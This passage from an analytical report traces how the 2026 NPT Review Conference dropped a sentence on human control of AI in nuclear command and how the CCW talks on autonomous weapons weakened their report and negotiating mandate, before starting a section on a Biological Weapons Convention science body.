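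Three days later, in Rev.3, a single reference to emerging technologies in a list of risk-reduction topics replaced the paragraph, as Elbahtimy noted in *One Day To Go* (2026). The president had deleted the commitment on human control and made the passage on AI more general, but he kept the word "benefits", which he had introduced in Rev.2. He also weakened the surrounding text, changing the draft's request to the nuclear-weapon states from "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" to "explore voluntary measures".

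Published accounts differ on whether any of the language remained in the final draft. InDepthNews (2026) reported that language on AI in nuclear command and control was "dropped entirely", and listed it among the subjects the president cut on the last night. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a press summary of the closing meeting, quotes the phrase on emerging technologies from the last draft. Both accounts can be right, because the phrase mentions neither AI nor command and control.

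The UN summary calls the last draft Rev.4, while *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) calls it CRP.4. They evidently describe the same text, since both report a bracketed paragraph on Iran and the removal of passages on nuclear sharing, the Korean peninsula and safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The general phrase therefore very probably stayed to the end. The human-control sentence had gone about a day before the final night's cuts, so those cuts do not explain its removal.

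### Who objected

The paragraph drew support from both sides of the conference's usual divide, between states that want to abolish nuclear weapons and states that rely on them for protection. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, list the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those who endorsed some version of it. Most members of the Movement want abolition, while South Korea relies on American nuclear weapons. Cambodia argued that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

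Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary, according to Sethi and Samudra, who give only the gist of its case. Russia may have meant that humans already control its weapons and always will, that the subject belongs in another forum, or only that it disliked the sentence. The president could have inferred little from the objection, at least as they report it, about whether Russia was ready to block the whole document or whether softer wording would have satisfied it.

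InDepthNews states that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, and no source names any other objector. In its reports on the second and third weeks, the Arms Control Association described objections by the United States, France, China and Russia to many other passages, but none to the language on human control. These reports give only limited support to the claim that Russia objected alone, because the Association did not report Russia's objection either.

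Other accounts suggest that Russia was not alone in opposing the language. Elbahtimy expected the deletion to ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", but did not name them. Sethi and Samudra hold the nuclear-armed states jointly responsible. The General Assembly had made the same demand of those states in a resolution the previous autumn, and the two analysts conclude that they want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip, though they offer no direct evidence for this motive. Still, a government that promises at home that humans will always decide may well not want a treaty conference to hold it to that promise.

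The final argument over the paragraph probably took place in private. The open reading of Rev.2 on Monday 18 May got slightly further than Elbahtimy reported. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), an automatic transcript of the afternoon, records the president announcing that delegates had finished the preamble and moving on to the operative paragraphs. According to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026), observers could follow the debate only as far as paragraph 14 because some states asked to close the meeting on Tuesday. The language on human control was in paragraph 59, and the president had removed it by Wednesday evening.

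Russia is the only documented opponent, but there may have been others. It may have been the only state to object publicly to the first two drafts and then found allies in private. Under the consensus rule, one state's opposition was enough to keep the language out.

### How the president cut the text

Viet tried to keep the document short from the start. Draft Zero was 13 pages long and concisely written, which gave delegations fewer sentences to dispute, and the final draft was eight pages. He said at the end that his goal had been "to make everyone equally unhappy".

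The open reading on 18 May shows the difficulties the president faced. Delegates spent much of the afternoon on whether to add "in conformity with all the provisions of the Treaty" to a preambular paragraph about peaceful nuclear technology. Australia, Germany and the United States wanted the addition, while Egypt, Brazil and others saw adding it to such paragraphs as a new condition on their rights. Mexico asked the president to restore "diplomatic means" in place of "peaceful means" two paragraphs earlier. He pleaded with delegations not to propose additional text, but several did.

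The same session shows why a chair may prefer deletion to redrafting. Paragraph 2 noted "ongoing discussion" of nuclear sharing, the practice of stationing one state's nuclear weapons on an ally's territory. The United States wanted that sentence removed. Its delegate said that if the sentence stayed, the text would also have to mention one state's opaque and rapid nuclear build-up, an evident reference to China. The Netherlands complained that the president had repeatedly ignored its proposals for a more balanced paragraph, and so asked him to delete it. Germany likewise asked for either deletion or several new paragraphs on other subjects. Each addition would have drawn new objectors, while deletion disappointed only the paragraph's supporters. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, defended the paragraph as a modest first step. It stayed in Rev.3 but was missing from the final draft.

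The president abandoned this method in Rev.3, cutting the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and the preambular ones from 19 to seven. On 21 May he told the plenary that there would be no second paragraph-by-paragraph reading, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). He asked delegations to judge the document as a whole, to consider whether they could accept each paragraph rather than how to improve it, and to raise only what they "absolutely cannot accept".

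The request was sensible with a day left, but it favoured those who wanted less in the text. To restore a sentence, a government would have had to say that it could not accept a document without that sentence, and few would have gone that far over AI. The paragraph's supporters therefore had little chance of getting it back after 20 May.

Rev.3 would also have required each nuclear-weapon state to present a report on its disarmament record to a plenary session at each review conference and answer questions that other parties had submitted in advance. Elbahtimy considered this the most concrete element of the draft. It might have made up for the losses on human control and arms control, at least for non-nuclear states that cared more about general accountability than about any one subject.

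The president then weakened the reporting provisions as well. His midnight draft limited the reports to the next review cycle, dropped the requirement for an interactive discussion, and moved the discussion to a "private plenary", which probably meant a meeting without civil society. He also removed the remaining passages on nuclear sharing, North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia principles. Elbahtimy writes that the president had concluded that no redrafting could resolve these differences. Many non-nuclear-weapon states suspected heavy lobbying by the nuclear powers. By then they had lost the disputed passages and much of what they were to receive in exchange.

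### Whether technology fared worse than older subjects

Comparing the technology clause with other disputed passages helps show whether it was especially vulnerable. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 has not entered into force because nine states, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) of 2017 bans the weapons outright, and the nuclear-armed states reject it.

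| Subject | Early drafts | Final draft | Known objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human control | Commitment to human control; AI named | One general phrase on emerging technologies | Russia |
| New START | Call for talks on a successor, later also for keeping its limits | Nothing | United States |
| No first use | Call on nuclear-weapon states to pledge it | Nothing | United States, Russia |
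| Nuclear sharing | Concern about new arrangements | Nothing | United States, several NATO allies |
| North Korea | Concern about its weapons programmes | Nothing | Russia, Iran |
| Zaporizhzhia plant | Reference to principles for its safety | General language on attacks on nuclear facilities | Russia |
| CTBT | Urgency of its entry into force | Need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify; support for test moratoriums | United States |
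| TPNW | Neutral reference | Reference kept | France, United States |

Technology did not fare noticeably worse than the other subjects. Four older subjects disappeared completely, while technology kept a phrase. Rev.3 also cut just over half of all operative paragraphs in one step, so the human-control paragraph would have had a roughly even chance of disappearing even if the president had chosen at random. The comparison covers only eight subjects, which were of unequal importance and among the most contested at the conference. It gives little support to the idea that diplomats cut technology first.

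Most of the lost passages would also have restricted or criticised a particular state or a small group of states. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* adds that they forced out every passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations, or even to hold discussions urgently. The human-control language fits this pattern, because only governments with nuclear weapons would have had to act on it. This supports the explanation that a clause is vulnerable when its burden falls on a few powerful states, whether or not it involves a new technology.

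The passages on the CTBT and the TPNW are harder to explain in this way, because both treaties are aimed at the nuclear powers, and at least one of those powers objected to each reference. The French delegation said it "cannot accept" the mention of the TPNW, but the mention stayed, so the president did not delete everything that a major power called unacceptable.

The CTBT had two advantages over human control. Earlier review conferences had endorsed its entry into force by consensus, so supporters could present the US position as a retreat from agreed language. The supporters were also numerous and organised. 187 states have signed the treaty, and 38 endorsed a joint statement on it at the conference. Flatoff and Kimball credit the treaty's supporters with defeating the US attempt to remove the language. The TPNW had no such history in NPT documents, because states negotiated it in 2017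 and no review conference has adopted a substantive final document since 2010. However, the reference to it was purely factual and required nothing of France or the United States.

The sentence on human control had neither protection, since it was new to NPT final documents and contained a request. Its supporters may also have had more urgent concerns. South Korea and Mexico had both backed human control, but their reported closing remarks focused on other issues. South Korea regretted that the draft could not convey "even a simple message" on North Korea. Mexico protested that the conference had trivialised nuclear use by replacing "any use" of nuclear weapons with "nuclear war" in a passage on humanitarian consequences. Summaries of closing statements are selective, so one or both governments may have mentioned human control, but the choice of complaints suggests that the president could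 drop the sentence without provoking serious opposition.

The record does not support the theory that technology clauses fail because their definitions are vague. Delegations did ask for clearer wording, but Rev.1 was more precise than Draft Zero about what humans should control, and Russia reportedly objected that the sentence was unnecessary, not that it was unclear.

### Why the deletion secured no document

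The conference failed mainly over Iran. In June 2025 and again from February 2026, the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, including nuclear sites under international inspection. Draft Zero had one passage on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finding that Iran was violating its inspection agreement, and another expressing concern about the attacks. Iran objected to the first and the United States to the second. Rev.1 dropped both, though it still named Iran's nuclear programme as a matter of concern.

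In Rev.3 the conference president added the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected the reference and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The paragraph containing the statement was the only one still in brackets in the final draft. Iran would have objected to keeping it, but the usual solution of deleting the disputed words was unavailable because the United States would have objected to that.

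On the last afternoon, Viet could have presented a version of the text and let one of the two governments reject it in public, but he decided not to, so no government had to block it. He told reporters that he had seen there was no consensus and had not put the document forward, so no state had blocked consensus. He also said he had wanted to remain neutral. The United States said it had been ready to join a consensus on the final draft and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Iran blamed the countries that had attacked it.

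No government had to state a formal objection, so it is also impossible to tell how many others would have objected. Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of failure but suggests that another dispute might have prevented agreement if Iran had not. It is also unknown whether Russia would have blocked the document over a sentence on human control.

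An attempt to save the paragraphs on the review process by adopting them as a separate decision also failed. The UN attributes the proposal to the United States, while Chatham House attributes it to the conference president. Japan supported the idea, but Russia rejected it and China objected to separating one part from the package. Chatham House also lists Iran among the opponents. The non-nuclear states therefore did not get even the diluted reporting sessions.

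The president, Viet, gave up the human-control paragraph and the conference still failed, though on 20 May he could not have been sure that it would. Elbahtimy thought an agreement was within reach until the final hours. But *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that Viet afterwards, on 2 June, called the failure "not surprising".

The cuts may have made failure slightly more likely. Each one removed an objection but also made the document less valuable to the states that had wanted the deleted passage. Elbahtimy found widespread indifference to the draft among the treaty's traditional supporters by the last day. Governments that expect little from a text have less reason to press Washington or Tehran to accept it. The loss of support probably wasn't decisive, given how firmly the two disagreed, but a chair who removes objections one at a time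 can easily overlook it.

The two previous conferences also failed over regional conflicts. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus because of a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant. No reported account attributes any of the three failures to a technology clause, so removing such clauses could hardly have prevented them.

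The 2022 draft included cybersecurity among the measures for protecting nuclear facilities, and in 2026 several states complained that Rev.1 was less specific on this point. During the reading of Rev.2, Germany asked to restore a phrase from the 2022 draft on carrying out the treaty. Delegations used both passages as benchmarks, although neither was agreed language. Supporters of human control can use Rev.2 in the same way at the next review conference, in 2031, but their opponents can reply that the president removed the sentence on human control before the 2026 conference ended.

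## How the autonomous weapons talks weakened their text in 2026

The CCW's parties reached two agreements on autonomous weapons in 2026, and both times they weakened the text in the final hours. In September, their expert group, the GGE, adopted a report that describes these weapons and sets out possible rules for them. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November, most governments wanted the group to negotiate a binding protocol next. After an all-night session, the conference instead asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether it would be binding. At the NPT conference in May, the president had dropped the language on human control, but the conference still didn't agree on a document. The concessions in Geneva did produce agreements, though governments and campaigners disagree about their value.

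### Twelve years of talks

CCW parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Those meetings ran from 2014 to 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then created the GGE, which started work in 2017 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

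Supporters of a ban had high hopes for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. But *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the states opposed. The conference merely extended the group's work. Its decision, quoted in a GGE document (United Nations, 2022), was that the group should "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and the verb "elaborate" returned five years later.

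In May 2023 the group agreed that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* notes. That November the parties asked it to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument, again by consensus, but left open what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). A Dutch diplomat calls this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could both accept the word.

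The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group for the next three years. It met for ten days a year, and from its second session in 2024 it worked on a rolling text he had drafted. After that session, Varella (2024) judged in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that the group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome. Delegates went through the text several times in 2025, and much of the argument was about definitions. The 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on describing the weapons as "lethal" because the word was already in the group's title and mandate.

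### What changed between December and September

By 18 December 2025 the group had "provisionally found consensus" on a text, with the usual proviso that no part was final until the whole text was. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) covers the description of the weapons, prohibitions, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. In January the chair explained his latest changes to observers. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) describes the observers as cautiously optimistic. The chair issued another version on 5 June, and the group met for the last time in the week ending 4 September.

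On the final Friday he proposed that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that the last day of a meeting lasts until the work is done. This let him date the report's adoption to Friday 4 September, although Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, puts it in the early hours of 5 September. At the CCW's preparatory committee the following week, delegations described what they had gained and lost. The comparison below draws on the automatic United Nations transcript of that meeting and on Human Rights Watch's account.

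| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed | "Control and human judgment" are needed |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | Law applicable in armed conflict |
| Unpredictable effects | Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | No such ban |
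| Changes to a mission by the weapon itself | No significant change without human intervention | Nothing |
| Legal review after modification | States should ensure it | Nothing |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Nothing |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability | Not mentioned, but in the June draft | Nothing |
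| Bias | Measures against bias in data and over-reliance on machines | Need to reduce bias recognised |
| Accountability | People remain responsible | Kept |

Treaty supporters had more reason to list losses than gains, so this list probably understates what the report contains. Brazil, for example, complained about several deletions but credited the report with baseline measures for putting human control into practice.

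The wording on human control changed only slightly, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the first version, "human" covers both nouns, but in the second a reader could take it to cover only "judgment". On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's delegate had urged the group to tie "human" to both words (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Italy later noted that they may exercise it "directly or indirectly".

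The loss of the rule on mission changes was more serious. In December the group had provisionally agreed that a weapon should not be able to significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. The rule addressed a problem specific to autonomous weapons, which is that the machine may carry out a different attack from the one a commander approved. A version of it was still in the draft on 1 September. Three days later, hours before adoption, Turkey was still giving its interpretation of a paragraph on functions performed within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to a United Nations transcript. Norway and France then listed the limit on mission changes among the report's omissions. Negotiators therefore probably removed it, or most of it, on the last night.

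Negotiators also dropped the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Brazil considered this ban part of existing law, so it thought the group had failed to restate obligations that states already have. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also regretted the loss. The ICRC had also sought a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the December text already lacked one, so its omission was not a late concession.

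Delegations disagreed about what remained of the prohibitions. France and Spain said the report preserved a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, while Cuba said it did not reflect that approach. The disagreement is understandable if the remaining prohibitions cover only what IHL already forbids. The ICRC's complaint was about generalisation, one of the five ways to weaken a clause. It said the report restates general principles and rules of IHL but gives no specific guidance to the people who develop and use the weapons.

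Brazil also regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. It said every earlier version of the rolling text had included them, but the December version contains none of these words. Their absence from that version fits complaints some participants made before the March session. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in March that users cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without these qualities. Ireland recalled that the terms were in the June draft, and on 1 September Human Rights Watch asked delegates to keep them. It seems that the chair restored the terms in the spring and the group removed them again in its last week.

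Human Rights Watch says that the final report covers only international humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law. Brazil, Ireland and the chair instead spoke of international law "applicable in armed conflict". That phrase may be slightly broader, since human rights law can also apply during a war, but a government that wants the narrow reading can now defend it more easily.

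### What supporters gained

The clearest gain was a description of the weapons, which the group had sought for years. The December version describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In the final session, delegates argued about when human involvement takes a weapon outside this description. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation said that if the people planning an attack have chosen the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement, even if they have not chosen when to engage it.

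Before the adoption, the chair read into the record his understanding that a system meets the paragraph's description because of what it can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. Under the chair's reading, a government cannot exempt a weapon by saying that the weapon was designed for something else. A system still meets the description if an operator gives it only a category of targets and it selects among them itself. It falls outside the description if people have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

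Turkey put its own understanding on record at the same session. It said it would join the consensus only if the elements created no new legal obligations, and that it read every "must" in the text as restating duties each state already had. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Future negotiators will be able to cite both Turkey's reading and the chair's.

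The United States praised the agreed description as flexible and clear, and Russia welcomed the report that contained it, but both still opposed a mandate for binding rules two months later. This suggests that governments' fear of committing themselves to vague definitions, one explanation for weak technology clauses, was not the main obstacle in Geneva. If it had been, opposition to binding rules should have softened once the group agreed on the description.

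Earlier agreement did not reliably protect wording. The 2019 principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine survived. The 2023 report included the duty to comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, but the group narrowed the reference to law and removed design and development. Some participants had also described the wording on predictability as previously agreed. A government that has accepted a phrase in a discussion document may well refuse it when the next step could be a treaty.

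### Who asked for the cuts

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but did not name them. Neither account links each deletion to a government, so the evidence that Russia and the United States pushed for changes is stronger than the evidence that either one removed a particular line.

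The American statement may help explain one of them. It listed topics on which the group "did not have enough time" to reach consensus, including when and how states should review modified systems. The December text had a provisionally agreed sentence on such reviews. Lack of time may explain why delegates could not settle a new dispute about that sentence, but not why the dispute arose so late.

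The deletions then shaped the debate over what to do next. The United States argued that experts needed more time because topics were missing from the text. Norway and the ICRC said that states could settle those topics in treaty negotiations and should not use them as a reason for delay. A government that gets a provision removed can therefore cite the gap later as proof that the subject is not ready, whether or not it planned to.

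### The Russian and American case

Russia told the preparatory committee that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions" and expected autonomous weapons to bring big advantages, including less of the harm that IHL exists to limit. Russia called human control an important element of compliance but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. According to Jurist, a legal news site, Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it argued for balancing humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

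This position helps explain Russia's reported objection to the human-control paragraph at the NPT conference. In Geneva, Russia endorsed the principle of human control but resisted having other states specify what it means. It may have called the NPT reference unnecessary for the same reason, although the CCW statement does not mention nuclear weapons.

The United States focused more on method, telling the committee that developing an instrument would require more detailed legal and technical work than before. It asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions per year and perhaps specialist subgroups. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they carry out their obligations. Its preference for national action became clearer before the review conference. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian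 report, says that the United States largely favours leaving controls to individual states, in line with international humanitarian law.

Treaty supporters answer that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The disagreement is partly about whether general rules are specific enough. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, for example, but do not state how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision. The United States itself said states needed to clarify how existing rules apply. This weakens the Russian claim that existing law is sufficient, but does not show that the clarification has to be binding.

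Others shared some of these concerns. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Singapore, which had helped write a working paper on the options, feared that a premature treaty would be ineffective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. This version of the compliance argument for consensus is sensible for this subject, but it also gives those states a strong influence over the timing of any treaty.

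### How many states wanted binding rules

Support had grown quickly. The briefing paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) reported that 42 states had declared a "need for urgent action" to regulate these weapons in September 2025, but warned that individual great powers could block a decision. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW parties. In early September the count reached 76 states, 70 of them parties, which made supporters a majority of the treaty's 128 members. Halfway through the review conference, the coalition published a figure of 98.

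The last figure measures something slightly different. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. This wider category probably explains some of the increase from 76, and some of the 98 may not be CCW parties. Even if all of them were, 30 parties were not on the list, so Russia and the United States were the most important states withholding support, but not the only ones.

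Supporters also differed on how fast to move. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. In October, a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny describes an Irish-led plan for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, followed by a draft protocol that year. Another proposal, for a protocol by 2028, later attracted a clear majority at the conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. He and the ICRC repeated their call for bans and restrictions in August, though the Associated Press's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) notes that they did not ask for a blanket ban.

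### Five days in November

On the opening day, 16 November, Reuters reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). That morning, Russia blocked the adoption of the conference's agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, 2026, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*). Russia had already used this issue to obstruct earlier CCW meetings. The dispute took up time in a week that was already too short, although Russia's long record of objecting to observers suggests that delay was not its only aim.

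*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. It describes how the proposed task for the GGE changed between midweek and Saturday morning.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with its operative parts in brackets and weaker alternatives added |
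| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", without the word "framework" |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Later still | An instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
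| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

One of Thursday's alternatives replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs in the 2023 mandate, which would have given the group roughly the same task it had just finished. Another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Delegates also argued about the purpose of the new rules, and produced a sentence in which the group would mostly clarify or codify existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary".

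The CCW is already a framework for protocols, and Løvold writes that nobody really knew how Friday's "framework protocol" would fit under it. Dropping the word "framework" therefore made the proposal clearer, and arguably stronger. Supporters retreated in the next two versions, first reducing the protocol to a presumption and then giving up the presumption.

By 2:00 the text no longer settled whether the result would be binding. Russia still objected, reportedly to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase closely matches the treaty's full name, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Its removal is further evidence that familiar wording does not survive if a government objects to what it would now mean.

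In a single night, negotiators used four of the five ways to weaken a clause. They chose a weaker verb, replaced "protocol" with the more general "instrument", deleted the prohibitions and restrictions, and postponed the decision on legal force.

The change of verb may have mattered least. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal by Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. Unlike the CCW parties, however, the Assembly named a convention as the goal. If the CCW parties had agreed to "elaborate a protocol", supporters would have had most of what they wanted.

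### How far other accounts confirm the sequence

Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. However, less involved sources confirm its account of how the talks began and ended. Jurist, which links to the draft final document, reports that delegates gave the GGE a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the end of the drafting, when the group is to make a recommendation.

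The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the most disputed change, telling AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that delegates emerged with the compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. A second Guardian summary, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), says the talks ended just before 5:00 and also attributes the failure of the stronger mandate to Russia.

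Løvold is the only source for the versions between Thursday evening and 2:00 on Saturday. They are plausible because each differs from the next by a few words, as is usual when delegations trade concessions on a screen. But the exact order could be slightly wrong, and so could the attribution of motives. Thöni spoke of "some countries", while Løvold names only Russia as objecting in the last hours.

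The American role in those hours is particularly unclear. NPR reports that the United States had proposed a five-year period to discuss optional guidelines, so it wanted a weaker result than the majority did. Løvold says that supporters made concessions to get both Russia and the United States to agree, but does not say what the United States thought of the 2:00 text. Since Russia was still objecting, the United States did not have to reveal whether it would have blocked the text on its own.

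Russia's red line is also uncertain. According to corridor talk, its head of delegation said that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow any negotiations. That may have been true, or it may have been a bargaining tactic of the kind described by the theory of two-level games. At three in the morning, the other delegations had no way to check which was the case.

Russia and the United States both made concessions, so Løvold's conclusion that they "got what they had sought" is a little too strong. The United States had asked for five years and optional guidelines, but accepted two years and the possibility of a binding result. Russia had said in September that the group should remain a forum for discussions, but accepted a mandate to draft an instrument. Both kept what they cared about most, the ability to block binding rules later.

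### Why the majority gave way

Any party could have blocked the final text, including those that supported a treaty. In September, Brazil had called a simple continuation of the group's deliberations "not an acceptable outcome". Ireland had ruled out a rollover of the mandate. Panama had doubted whether the group was worth keeping without a negotiating mandate, and had suggested cutting its meetings to five days at most.

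But the supporters would have hurt their own cause by objecting. The GGE's mandate expired in 2026, so without a decision its work would have stopped, and Russia and the United States would have remained as free to develop autonomous weapons as before. The supporters preferred even a weak mandate to none. Every government had the same veto, but in practice it was useful only to those that could accept the status quo.

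Russia may have agreed to a drafting mandate at all because a complete failure in Geneva would have encouraged supporters to take the issue elsewhere. It had called the CCW the best platform for the subject and said that discussing it in other forums would be counterproductive.

The supporters had also given up part of their leverage two months earlier. They accepted the deletions in September largely because they expected the report to serve as a basis for negotiations. Cuba called the weakened text a "sufficient foundation", and Norway and the ICRC described it in similar words. Once the report was adopted, the supporters could no longer trade their consent to it for a better mandate. If the report and the mandate had been decided together, they could have refused a weak report unless negotiations came with it, though they would have risked losing both.

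### An empty agreement or a first basis for rules

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The critics' main worry is slow progress, because armies are already using AI to help select targets and two more years of talks may produce only optional rules.

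Officials gave a more favourable account. Switzerland called the decision a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. In September, in den Bosch had described the experts' report as a "monumental result" that put the talks in a stronger position than ever. Germany called it excellent given how far apart governments had been. All of them had reasons to present their work as a success, but some of the treaty's strongest supporters had also described the report as a solid basis for rules.

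Earlier in the year, Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warned against judging the talks by a "ban or bust" standard. It argued that states may agree on more than they realise, but allowed that a closer look could also reveal deeper differences. The talks have moved forward by a less demanding standard. The group was assigned to develop "possible measures" in 2021, "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. Thöni expects the next stage to sort out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate, even though the mandate no longer includes the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

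The favourable reading fits the September report better than the November mandate. The report describes the weapons in agreed terms and recognises the need for human judgement, and agreement on either was not assured in the CCW a few years ago. The mandate adds a deadline and the word "instrument", but the experts must reach consensus on the content, and then the parties must reach consensus on the legal form. In 2028, Russia or the United States will be able to object at either stage.

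## Why a science review body for biological weapons waits on other disputes

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have spent four years designing a science and technology mechanism, a standing body of experts that would assess advances in biology and advise governments on them. Most delegations support it, and by the end of August 2026 the parties had provisionally agreed on most of its terms. But the mechanism is one part of a report that also covers foreign assistance, export controls and verification, and the parties must adopt the whole report by consensus. A dispute about export licences can therefore hold up the science body even if everyone accepts the text that describes it, whereas in the nuclear and autonomous-weapons talks governments objected to particular wording on a technology.

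The science review body still did not exist on 7 December 2026, when the Working Group on strengthening the convention opened its tenth session, the last under its current mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the convention had no permanent body to assess scientific developments, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Working Group's draft would create the scientific body and the cooperation mechanism, and start new talks on verification.

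### What the parties lack

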